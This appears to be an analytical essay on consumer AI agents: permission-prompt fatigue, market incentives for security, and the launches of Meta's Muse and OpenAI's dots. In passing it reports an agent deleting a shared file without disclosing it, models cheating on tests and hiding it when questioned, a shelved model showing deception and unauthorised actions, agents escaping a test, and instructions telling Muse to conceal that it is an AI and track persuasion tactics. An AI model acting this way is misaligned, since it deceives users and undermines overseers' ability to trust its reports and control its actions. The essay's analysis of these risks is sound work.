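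Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average cost is six minutes per user per year, or 0.98 seconds a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. In general, a precaution is worthwhile only if

ΔCost < Δp · H

where Δp is how much it reduces the chance of harm and H is the size of the harm. Herley added that experts tend to describe the worst case while users respond to the average one, and that warnings can be almost all false alarms. For one common browser warning, Herley could find no evidence that it had ever saved anybody from harm.

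The same test applies to a single permission prompt. Let c be the cost of reading it, q the chance that it is dangerous, d the chance that a reader notices the danger, and L the loss she would avoid. Reading is worthwhile if

c < q · d · L

If reading takes eight seconds and the user values her time at $30 an hour, c is 6.7 cents. With a loss of $2,000 and a 60% chance of noticing the danger, reading is worthwhile if more than one prompt in 18,000 is dangerous. If she would notice only 13.6% of dangerous prompts, as the testers did, the threshold rises to about one in 4,000. Users who don't understand prompts therefore gain less from reading them and have a good reason to stop.

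Present bias matters less here. If a user with β = 0.7 wouldn't feel the loss until later, she would read prompts only if more than one in 12,600 was dangerous, instead of one in 18,000. A few thousand harmless approvals can discourage her from reading far more strongly, because they may convince her that q is zero.

Nobody has published a good estimate of q for consumer agents, so we can't calculate whether ignoring prompts is sensible. Herley had the same problem with advice about passwords and other security measures, and relied partly on the fact that users had rejected the advice, which assumes they had judged it correctly. Much of the argument also depends on banks refunding stolen money, but a bank can't undo the copying of someone's inbox.

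Research on habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated, suggests that the decline is at least partly automatic. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains and tracked the eyes of 15 people who viewed computer security warnings on five consecutive days, seeing each warning four times a day. As the warnings recurred, the participants' brain responses weakened and their eyes settled on fewer points. Their attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week.

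The overnight recovery is hard to explain as a reasoned judgement about risk, since the participants had learned nothing new about the warnings while they were away. Attention also fell more slowly for the half of the warnings that changed their look between viewings, with a red background, a symbol or a small animation. This too is hard to explain as a judgement about risk, since a new look shouldn't change someone's decision that a warning isn't worth reading.

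Vance and colleagues then ran a three-week test outside the laboratory, in which participants installed phone apps and saw an average of fewer than five permission warnings a day. They heeded the warnings less and less, though the decline was again slower when the warnings' appearance varied. The university's summary, BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), reports that people heeded the varied warnings 20% more of the time. So attention can fade even when people see only a few warnings a day, far fewer than a programmer sees in an afternoon with an agent.

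Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues showed 22 people security warnings and ordinary screenshots six times each (*Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, 2020). Some brain regions responded more strongly to the warnings, but their response faded at a similar rate for both kinds of image. Activity also rose in areas associated with mind wandering. These results suggest that a warning's content does little to keep the brain's response from fading with repetition.

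Brain imaging can't settle the matter, though. Participants in the scanner faced no harm from ignoring a warning, so it was sensible for them to lose interest. Kirwan and colleagues also describe an unresolved dispute about why the response weakens. One theory is that the nerve cells tire, and the other is that the brain learns to expect the image and stops processing it fully. If the second theory is right, habituation is itself a kind of learning, but the brain is learning what will appear on the screen, not whether it is dangerous.

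Two older experiments that Vance and colleagues summarise resemble the planted command more closely. Bravo-Lillo and others showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed at once. In a later experiment, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to a third of what it had been. These results are similar to Anthropic's 13.6% and its fall from 17% to 5%. The similarity is partly luck, but the researchers had no AI agent to sell.

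Programmers' accounts of their own habits fit both views. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading the requests defeated the purpose of working faster, since "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

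Yet 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Some interviewees also said they relaxed when the agent was working in an isolated environment where it could do little harm. People who have learned which requests need attention should behave this way. But these are self-reports, and the testers' approval of clearly dangerous commands gives reason to doubt them. As with privacy, people may sincerely describe a rule they don't follow.

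Selective attention also works only if a user can recognise dangerous prompts before reading them. She can recognise a plan, because it looks different from everything else, or a request she knows will delete something, but not a harmful command that arrives in the same box as the fifty harmless ones before it. Skipping most prompts may therefore be a reasonable choice and still leave them almost useless as protection.

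### Prompts in a consumer agent

Most of this evidence comes from programmers. The closest independent test with ordinary consumers is Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which excluded people working in the software industry. The study had no company sponsor, and Yan registered the analysis plan in advance. The final sample of 113 Americans supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, calendar entries and a trip to the airport. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with the trip budget.

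One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let 94.1% of the necessary actions through. They spent 142 seconds on the decisions in total, or about eight seconds per prompt.

A second group of 44 people saw prompts only when an AI model flagged an action as doubtful. The model flagged all seven cases of overreach, and the group blocked 53.9% of the overreach. The 35 people in a third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, mainly because they approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests they were asked about.

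| Overreaching action | Approved, prompts for everything | Approved, prompts under own "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

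The right-hand column leaves out people who had chosen "never" or "allow" for that kind of action, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. People who chose "never" would probably have refused the prompt too, which explains some of the difference. But choosing "ask" didn't commit anyone to saying no. Yan suggests that "ask" looks like a cautious middle option but only postpones the decision. For private information, "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions and no necessary ones, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

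People who had to approve everything did much better than Anthropic's testers. Almost all of them allowed a harmless phone call, but most refused a public post that would tell strangers they were away from home. Excluding the phone call, they blocked about 68% of the agent's overreach. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, so people could understand what they were approving.

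They also had more reason to pay attention. Seven of their 18 prompts were for actions they hadn't asked for, while Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. By the formula above, reading prompts is far more worthwhile when 39% are unwanted than when 1% are. The session lasted about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue. The 59.6% is therefore probably higher than a consumer agent's users would manage after a month, when most prompts are for actions they want. But participants had no money or data at stake, and people might take more care with their own bank accounts.

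Meta's decision to have Muse prompt only for sensitive actions makes sense on this evidence. Fewer routine prompts mean less repetition, and a larger share of the remaining ones will deserve attention. But this works only if the software correctly identifies which actions are sensitive. In late October 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps, including those for work other than programming, but its published tests of the feature cover only Claude Code.

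Users are unlikely to notice if their own attention fades. Participants in all three of Yan's groups reported a high degree of control, with no reliable difference between groups, even though those who wrote their own rules let through about 50% more overreach than those who approved every action.

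## How consumer demand affects the release of agents

Customers who can't tell how well a safeguard works, like the people in Yan's experiment, can't reward the company that built the better one. This gives companies a reason to release agents sooner and with weaker protection than well-informed customers would want.

### Markets where buyers can't see quality

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how hidden quality can ruin a market. His example was used cars, where sellers know which cars are bad (the "lemons") and buyers don't. Suppose cars are worth anything from $0 to $20,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to buyers. At a price of $10,000, owners will sell only if they value their cars at less than that. The average car on offer is then worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay $10,000.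 The same happens at any other price p, because the average car on offer is worth at most ¾p to buyers. No cars are sold, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

The market for AI agents hasn't collapsed like this, but a weaker version of the argument still applies. If customers can't tell a secure agent from an insecure one, they will pay the same for both, and the company that spent more on security gets little back.

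Security flaws in agents can be harder for buyers to detect than defects in cars. The owner of a bad car usually finds out within months, but someone whose agent leaked her inbox may never know. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni used the term "credence qualities" for qualities that buyers can't judge even after using a product. Users can see how fast and useful an agent is on the first evening, but much of its security is a credence quality. The companies don't know everything about their agents' security either, whereas the sellers in Akerlof's model know exactly how good their cars are.

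Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, applied Akerlof's argument to software in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). He added that software is expensive to write and cheap to copy, often becomes more useful as more people use it, and is inconvenient to replace. The first company to attract many customers can therefore keep them for years. Anderson concluded that it is often rational to release a product early and fix its security in later versions.

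Personal agents fit this description only partly. An agent that has learned its user's habits and can access a dozen of her accounts is a nuisance to replace, but someone who installed it last week loses little by leaving. Agents are also expensive to run. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reports that Muse's free tier allows up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) a week, so each active free user costs Meta money. An early lead is probably worth having, but it is less secure than that of a company that sells an operating system.

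### What a month's delay is worth

Customers' attitudes to risk affect when a company releases an agent. Suppose a company could release an agent to ten million users today, but another month of security work would cut expected losses by $4 per user, or $40 million in total.

The company can recover some of the $40 million if customers will pay more for the safer agent, or if more of them choose it. They won't pay more than the improvement seems worth to them. If their β is 0.7, present bias reduces its value to $28 million. If their θ is 0.25, so that they take into account only a quarter of the true expected loss, its value falls to $7 million:

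0.7 × 0.25 × $40 million = $7 million

If the agent would earn $15 million during the month, the company does better by releasing it now.

Waiting would still be better overall. If going without the agent for a month cost users $1 each, the delay would cost $10 million in lost convenience and $15 million in lost profit. It would save $40 million, so users and the company together would be $15 million better off.

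Waiting costs the company more if it has a competitor. Suppose half a million customers would sign up with a rival during the month, and each would have brought the company $20 of profit over time. The delay then costs $25 million instead of $15 million.

| Customers' β and θ | Value they place on the safer agent | Company waits, no rival? | Company waits, with a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.7, θ = 0.25 | $7 million | No | No |
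| β = 1, θ = 0.25 | $10 million | No | No |
| β = 0.7, θ = 0.6 | $16.8 million | Yes | No |
| β = 0.7, θ = 1 | $28 million | Yes | Yes |
| β = 1, θ = 1 | $40 million | Yes | Yes |

Fully informing customers about the risk changes the company's decision even if they remain impatient, whereas making them perfectly patient doesn't change it if they still underestimate the risk. Most of the extra $10 million is a loss to the company but not to society, because the rival gains those customers. If the rival's agent is less secure, though, waiting puts the customers who switch in more danger, and a company can use this as an argument for hurrying.

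Even $7 million is a generous estimate, because it assumes customers can see that the month's work made this agent safer. If they know only that agents in general are risky, they will be equally wary of all of them, and the company will recover nothing. Raising θ with general warnings would then reduce demand for every agent without giving the safer one an advantage.

The example leaves out harm to other people, such as those who wrote to the user, and counting that harm would strengthen the case for waiting. It also leaves out what an incident would cost the company. If a serious breach would lose it $200 million in future business, a delay that made the breach five percentage points less likely would be worth $10 million. Together with the $7 million, that would be enough to make the company wait, unless it had a rival.

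A month's work might also achieve less than the example assumes. Anderson imagined a product with a million flaws. An attacker finds one, while a much larger team of testers finds 100,000. The chance that the testers have found the attacker's flaw is still only 10%. Some flaws are found only when outsiders can examine the product, such as the one a researcher reported to Meta nearly three weeks after Muse's launch. This is a reason to release an agent to a small group first, but it doesn't justify giving an unfinished one to millions of people.

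*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that first circulated in 2013, models competition between teams racing to build a very powerful AI. In the model, being careful slows a team down, and the winner's level of care determines whether there is a disaster. Adding teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, so can letting teams know how far ahead or behind they are.

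That model fits consumer agents poorly because its race happens only once and the winner takes everything. A company that releases an agent second can still find plenty of customers, and its safety record affects its later sales, so it has less reason to skimp on safety.

### The launches of Muse and dots

The clearest evidence that a launch date put pressure on security work comes from Meta. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports that Meta's engineers found several serious flaws in the weeks before the 8 September launch. At least one could have let a user break out of the virtual machine running her agent and reach Meta's internal databases. The problem reached Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and security teams worked nights and weekends to fix it.

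An anonymous source at Meta told Koebler that managers wanted the fixes made without delaying the launch, and described "half-baked protections being rushed out". An internal post by Meta executives said the effort began on 27 August and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Muse came out less than two weeks after the effort began, so some of the work probably continued after people started connecting their accounts.

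The complaint about half-baked protections comes from one person, although Koebler also saw internal documents about the flaws. Koebler says a security push before a big launch is not necessarily unusual, and Meta said it was proud of its work to make Muse safe. A Meta vice president also said the company had delayed Muse earlier to improve its security. Both accounts can be true, since a company can delay a product once and then refuse to delay it again.

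The source also did not explain why the date mattered so much. Meta may have feared losing customers to a rival, but it also had investors to impress and its annual Connect conference to hold on 23 September. The account supports the claim that a deadline limited the security work, but it does not show that customers' indifference to risk led to the deadline.

OpenAI's timing looks even more suggestive. It announced dots three weeks after Muse's launch and one day after confirming that it had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) said this might not be an ideal time to release a product with so much potential control.

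But three weeks is very little time to build an agent that connects to thousands of apps, so OpenAI must have started before Muse came out. It had been selling a simpler agent since July 2025, and it unveiled dots at DevDay, its developer conference, so the conference schedule alone could explain the date. Muse's success may have affected how OpenAI presented dots, or how soon it offered them on the $20 plan, but OpenAI has published nothing that would confirm or rule this out.

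Dots also didn't depend on the shelved model, so OpenAI could hold it back and still launch Dots on time. Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Altman and other executives emphasized this and described the older model as much better aligned, meaning that it more reliably does what people intend.

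Meta's spending shows that it wanted to gain users quickly. *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimates that Meta devoted 23% of its advertising spending to Muse in September and 39% in the first weeks of October. Muse rose from 73rd to 21st among US brands in how often people saw its advertisements. These shares and rankings don't show how many dollars Meta spent. Most of this advertising followed the launch, so it can't explain the launch date.

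Meta expects to make the money back later. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes Muse as the centrepiece of a plan to earn billions of dollars from AI, and Zuckerberg has said that Meta will fund it by taking a cut of transactions. A company paid this way earns money only from users who connect a card, and it earns more when they buy more through the agent. It may lose a sale whenever an extra permission prompt makes a user reconsider. Bad purchases would also lead to complaints and lost customers, so the plan doesn't reward recklessness. Unlike a flat subscription fee, though, it gives Meta an interest in broad access.

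Shops can limit this income by blocking agents. Amazon blocked Muse's attempts to buy from its site, arguing that the agent did not identify itself properly. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also trying to keep out Google's and OpenAI's agents.

### Differences that customers rarely see

On 1 December 2026, after both products had launched, the AI security company Gray Swan opened the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on its safety tests. One of the 17 tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

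The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each version of a scenario five times. The table lists some of the models and the average share of runs in which each one cheated.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
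| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the highest and lowest scores is far too large to be due to chance.

Akerlof thought that brand names could help when buyers can't see quality, because a company with a reputation to protect has a reason to maintain it. Brand is a poor guide here, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Customers can't rely on one safety score either. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection. In InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed was 2.3% for Gemini 4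 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Asking an agent whether it cheated on a task isn't a dependable way to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that every model it tested sometimes cheated on its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the rate was 12.6% for one OpenAI model and 7.8% for one Anthropic model, and that models often didn't disclose the cheating when questioned afterwards. A user who sees a finished task and a confident summary has little reason to check the work.

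These tests measure models, but consumers buy products built around them. A product that limits what its agent can do may prevent a badly behaved model from causing harm, while careless permissions can make even a well-behaved model dangerous. The test scenarios are also much closer to software work than to booking a hotel. The table therefore shows that models can behave very differently in ways a price list doesn't reveal, but it doesn't establish which personal agent is safest.

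Until recently, most public data on the safety of AI models came from the companies that make them. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes that independent results will start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as ability. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. Its results could help a company's technical staff choose a model, but it is much more doubtful that many consumers will look up reward-hacking scores before downloading a free app.

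### Why companies sometimes wait

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that companies don't simply release whatever customers will accept. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that it showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

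When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up something customers would have noticed. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement, particularly at handling tasks without human help, which is what dots are for. Jain told reporters that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised actions. Persistence makes an agent useful but can also lead it to overreach, and customers notice the usefulness first.

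OpenAI may not have lost much by shelving the model, though. It had already released three GPT-6 models in September, and it released a successor to the shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That was about a month after the planned October release, similar to the delay in the example.

OpenAI also had reason to fear another incident, because in July its agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. Deception by a new model might have damaged OpenAI's reputation with governments and businesses even if ordinary users had barely noticed. OpenAI's safety staff may also have thought the model too dangerous. It's unclear from the decision which of these motives mattered most, but OpenAI could have had any of them even if consumers didn't value security.

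Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company shouldn't make that decision. The example supports this concern, because a company that cared less about its reputation, or faced a stronger rival, could see the same test results and release the model.

Meta made security a large part of its case for Muse. It stressed that each agent runs in an isolated virtual machine, and that a separate program called Sentinel checks everything that leaves the machine. Purchases go through a service from the payments company Stripe that issues a single-use card number, so the agent never has the real one. Meta would have had little reason to build and advertise these protections if customers cared nothing for security.

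However, customers can see a company's promise of security much more easily than they can check whether the company has kept it. A company could therefore attract them with reassurance alone. Irrelevant reassurance made the MIT students more willing to give up data.

A promise is more informative if keeping it would be expensive for a company with a bad product. Meta offers researchers $300,000 for a flaw that lets them break out of a Muse virtual machine, and it would have to pay often if such flaws were easy to find. A well-informed buyer could use this reward as a sign of security, even without understanding the software. But it is little evidence about overreach, because an agent can overreach without anyone breaking out of the virtual machine.

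Business customers get more cautious treatment. OpenAI made dots available to individual Pro subscribers, but its Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers can use them only if an administrator switches them on. Large organisations have security staff who ask detailed questions before signing a contract, so in the model they have a higher θ. Hidden quality would predict this difference, because companies offer more protection to buyers who can recognise it. Another explanation is that organisations usually expect to control what software their staff use and may have legal duties to protect the data.

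A bad reputation could eventually discipline companies that consumers can't assess in advance. Muse gave consumers several reasons to worry in its first months. In Toronto, a man selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace let Muse reply to messages without asking him each time, and it arranged for a buyer to come to his building without the further confirmation he had expected. Meta reviewed the case and found no breach of its privacy controls. That may be accurate, but it is little comfort to someone whose agent has invited a stranger to their home.

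In October Meta suspended a feature for sharing Muse chats. Washenko (2026), in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed*, reports that researchers could read 6,800 shared conversations, some of which included internal company documents. In November Reuters described posts about Muse by Meta's own staff. One employee, who used Muse to check the weather for fishing, received two bank balances that weren't his and feared they belonged to another customer. The agent might equally have made them up, since other posts described made-up purchases. Meta called the mishaps isolated incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘An extreme privacy violation’*).

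Meta has responded to embarrassment by strengthening a safety warning in September and later withdrawing the sharing feature. Consumers have shown less sign of reacting. Muse's daily users grew by 15% in the week to 16 October, after the Toronto case and the first reports of security flaws. But Meta was advertising heavily, so growth might have been faster without the bad news, and the figure predates the exposed chats and the staff posts. A company that can replace worried users through advertising will feel less pressure from a damaged reputation, at least for a while.

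### Whether companies meet demand or create it

Companies may shape customers' preferences as well as respond to them, although the discussion so far has treated those preferences as fixed. If they do, users' willingness to take risks is partly a result of how companies design and sell agents.

Some of the demand for agents clearly came before Muse. OpenClaw became popular in January without a large company advertising it, and Meta built Muse partly to compete with agents of that kind. Siegler (2026), who had mocked Meta's AI efforts for months, calls Muse "pretty great" in *Meta's Amusing Muse*. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, estimated that his dot did about two hours of work for 15 minutes of his effort, though he acknowledged that the risks were real. Advertising can persuade people to install an app, but it is a weaker explanation for why they keep using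 it. Only 30% of Muse's US users came back after seven days, but that was higher than Sensor Tower's average of 19% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

Meta also works to increase that demand. In TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), Harry Booth examined Muse's internal instructions, which users can read through its file browser. The instructions tell the agent to "strengthen your relationship" with the user by adapting how it talks and noticing inside jokes, and never to refer to itself as AI in voice mode. The agent must also record which kinds of prompting work on each person, such as that a user "responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". The agents remove names and other identifying details, then pass on what they learn, such as when nudges are most persuasive.

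A Meta spokesperson didn't dispute these findings. The company says Muse remembers what matters to people so it can help them, that each person decides how much access it gets, and that it uses the anonymised lessons to improve the product. A timely reminder is useful to someone who wants to exercise or pay her bills. Meta could also use what Muse remembers about her to persuade her to connect another account, but Booth's article doesn't report that it has done so.

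Users may also give agents access without deciding to. An employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, a private messaging app, because she didn't remember giving it access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission to read notifications by default on Android phones. If he was right, Muse's access to Signal doesn't show that she wanted it to have that access, and counting connected services would overstate how much access people choose to give.

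In the model, a company can increase delegation by making the agent more useful (a higher b), easier to set up, or seemingly less risky (a lower θ). The first two changes can leave users better off. Making the risk seem smaller leads users to accept risks they would refuse if they understood them, and reduces what the company could earn by making the agent safer. A friendly mascot and a familiar tone might make the risk seem smaller by encouraging trust in the agent's judgement, although nobody has published an experiment testing whether Muse's mascot and tone have this effect.

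Meta could measure how much of the demand it creates. It could switch off nudges for one random group of users, turn off notification access by default for another, and compare how many accounts each group connected and whether they kept using the agent. If people connected fewer accounts but were just as satisfied, much of the extra access would have served Meta more than its users. If they soon connected the same accounts, the demand would have come from the users themselves.

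## Warnings, information and defaults

Muse may have read one employee's Signal notifications because of a default that Meta chose. Companies can also choose defaults and warnings that make users safer. Researchers have tested many of these on phones and websites, but only a few on AI agents. Some studies measure whether people notice a warning, and others measure whether they change a setting. Very few measure whether people suffer less harm.

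### Warnings

In 2011, Android phones asked for an app's permissions once, before installation. After pressing "Download", the user saw a list of what the app could reach, such as the camera or contacts, and could accept all of it or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others choose and install apps in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 42% of the laboratory group didn't know the list existed.

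Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about app permissions. People who use AI agents face some of the same questions, such as whether software that can read a calendar can also change it. The researchers also got one answer wrong at first because they didn't know that any app could open the photo library without permission.

Most survey respondents claimed to have cancelled an installation because of permissions, but only 20% of laboratory participants could describe a case in detail. Felt and colleagues hoped that this careful minority could warn others through app reviews. Such warnings might work for an app that requests too many permissions, but they help less with an agent that legitimately needs to read email and then encounters a malicious message.

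Browser warnings worked far better. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how users responded to 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome over about two months. Users continued past 7.2% of warnings about malicious software in Firefox and 23.2% in Chrome. For warnings about sites that try to steal passwords, the figures were 9.1% and 18.0%. Without a warning, nearly everyone would presumably have opened these pages, so the warnings stopped at least three visits in four.

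The Android list appeared for every app, harmless or not, whereas almost every browser malware warning was correct, so the warnings were worth reading. The browser warning also filled the page and blocked the site unless the user overrode it. It was therefore both information and a safe default, and the study can't separate the effects of the two.

Warnings that are often wrong were less effective. A browser shows a certificate warning when it can't verify a site's identity, often because the site's owner has set it up badly. Users clicked through 33.0% of these warnings in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. They clicked through Chrome's most common certificate error more often and faster than the rarer ones, which is consistent with warning fatigue.

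Akhawe and Felt conclude that design can have a very large effect, but they compared users of two browsers and did not assign designs at random. Chrome didn't let users past certificate warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figure leaves out cases in which people would probably have been careful. They estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Firefox also remembered exceptions, so someone who visited the same badly configured site every day counted once in Firefox but every day in Chrome.

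Extra clicks didn't seem to deter people. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to pass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users passed theirs more often. Firefox's certificate warning took three clicks, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. Users also rarely sought an explanation, clicking "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested warnings for users of AI agents. They gave 303 people ordinary tasks to do with an agent, such as picking a job candidate or handling email, and arranged for the agent to deceive them, for example through instructions hidden in a CV. People who saw a disclaimer at the start noticed a risk 8.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those who had a reminder on the screen throughout and 25.0% for those who got alerts that interrupted the task. The difference between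 the reminder and the alerts could easily be due to chance.

Alerts helped most when the agent's work was easy to check. For web searches, the rate rose from 9.8% with the disclaimer to 50% with the alerts. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for trip planning, and from 9.3% to 15% for email. The alert group had 60 people, so the figures for single tasks are rough, but trips and email are the tasks the traveller wants help with. An alert can make her stop, but she would still have to check the itinerary to find out what was wrong.

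The warnings may also have made some people less careful. Those who missed the deception often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, and some said the alerts made them feel safer. People who got alerts rated the experience as the most pleasant, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that users welcome this kind of friction. But the highest ratings came from people who had missed the attack, who gave an average of 4.59, compared with 3.96 among those who noticed it.

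A study of chatbots shows that awareness doesn't necessarily change behavior. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) had 45 people install a browser extension that checked answers from ChatGPT and Claude for problems such as invented facts or unjustified certainty. The extension hid its findings for the first week. In the second, it marked doubtful answers and explained what might be wrong. Participants could earn up to $40 by rating these marks, so they had a good reason to read them.

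Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. Yet they asked for sources, checked facts or challenged the chatbot after 10.8% of the marked answers, compared with 8.7% when the marks were hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study was small and had no separate control group, so it could have missed a modest improvement. The tool also marked 44% of answers, which may have been too many for participants to take each warning seriously.

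Participants reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often in the week with warnings. This may be risk compensation, where people take more risk because a safeguard makes an activity feel safer. One participant felt more comfortable trusting answers that the tool had not marked. Two to three weeks after the study, 26 of the 45 said they now checked answers more than they had before it, but this was self-reported.

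Previewing an agent's work has a similar weakness. The people who compared an agent's drafts with their own messages could read the drafts in full, and many still preferred drafts that revealed things they would rather have kept private.

### Information and labels

A label can reach people before they commit to a product. Since December 2020, Apple has required apps in its store to carry a standard label listing the data they collect, like the nutrition label on food. Bian, Ma and Tang (2023), in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, compared iPhone apps with the Android versions of the same apps. After the labels appeared, weekly downloads of the iPhone versions fell by 14% relative to Android. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Data Privacy Concerns Impact Firm Performance*, the effect was stronger for apps that invaded privacy more and for apps that were easy to replace. One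 would expect this pattern if people read the labels and acted on them.

Still, 14% is a surprisingly large effect for a label that many people never see. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) points out that Apple puts the label far down an app's page, where users may not reach it before deciding to install, and doesn't check that it is accurate. Developers also had some control over when a label appeared, and Garg and Telang (2022), in *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand*, found that those who collected more intrusive data timed their app updates strategically. Apple then limited tracking in April 2021, which made it harder to target advertisements for iPhone apps. In a comparison that runs into that period, some of the effect attributed to the labels could be due to weaker advertising.

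Fewer downloads don't necessarily mean less harm, because someone who avoids one app may install another that collects the same data. A label would also work better for some of an agent's risks than for others. The traveller could learn from it whether the provider trains its models on her requests, but not whether next week's email will contain a prompt injection.

Information about the individual user may have more effect than a general label. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) describes a system that shows people what AI can infer about them from the data on their phones. Seeing these inferences significantly changed what they said they would share in future. They might not act on these intentions, since information did not help the MIT students choose wallets that matched their stated preferences.

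Aridor and Goldberg (2025) registered a larger test of behavior, *Does Transparency Matter in Opaque Product Markets?*, with a planned sample of 1,500 to 5,000 people. A browser extension gives some participants easier access to websites' privacy policies and others a short summary, and records how they browse. The registration lists no results.

### Effort and timing

In 2015, Android began asking for each sensitive permission when an app first needs it, and letting users refuse one without losing the app. In 2017, Bram Bonné and colleagues reported on 157 people who used these prompts for six weeks. Participants accepted 84% of requests, but were more than twice as likely to refuse access to the microphone (23%) as to the calendar (10%). An all-or-nothing list doesn't let people be this selective. However, nobody randomly assigned people to the old and new systems, so it isn't clear how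 much the timing helped.

A reminder can also arrive after the user has granted access. Hazim Almuhimedi and colleagues (2015) sent 23 Android users messages about how often apps had collected their data, such as "Your location has been shared 5,398 times". In response, 95% of participants reviewed their permissions and 58% restricted some of them further. The messages linked straight to the settings, so they reduced effort as well as providing information, and the study was too small and short to show whether people would keep responding. In October, an agent could similarly tell the traveller how many times it had opened her inbox since the wedding in May and offer to disconnect the inbox.

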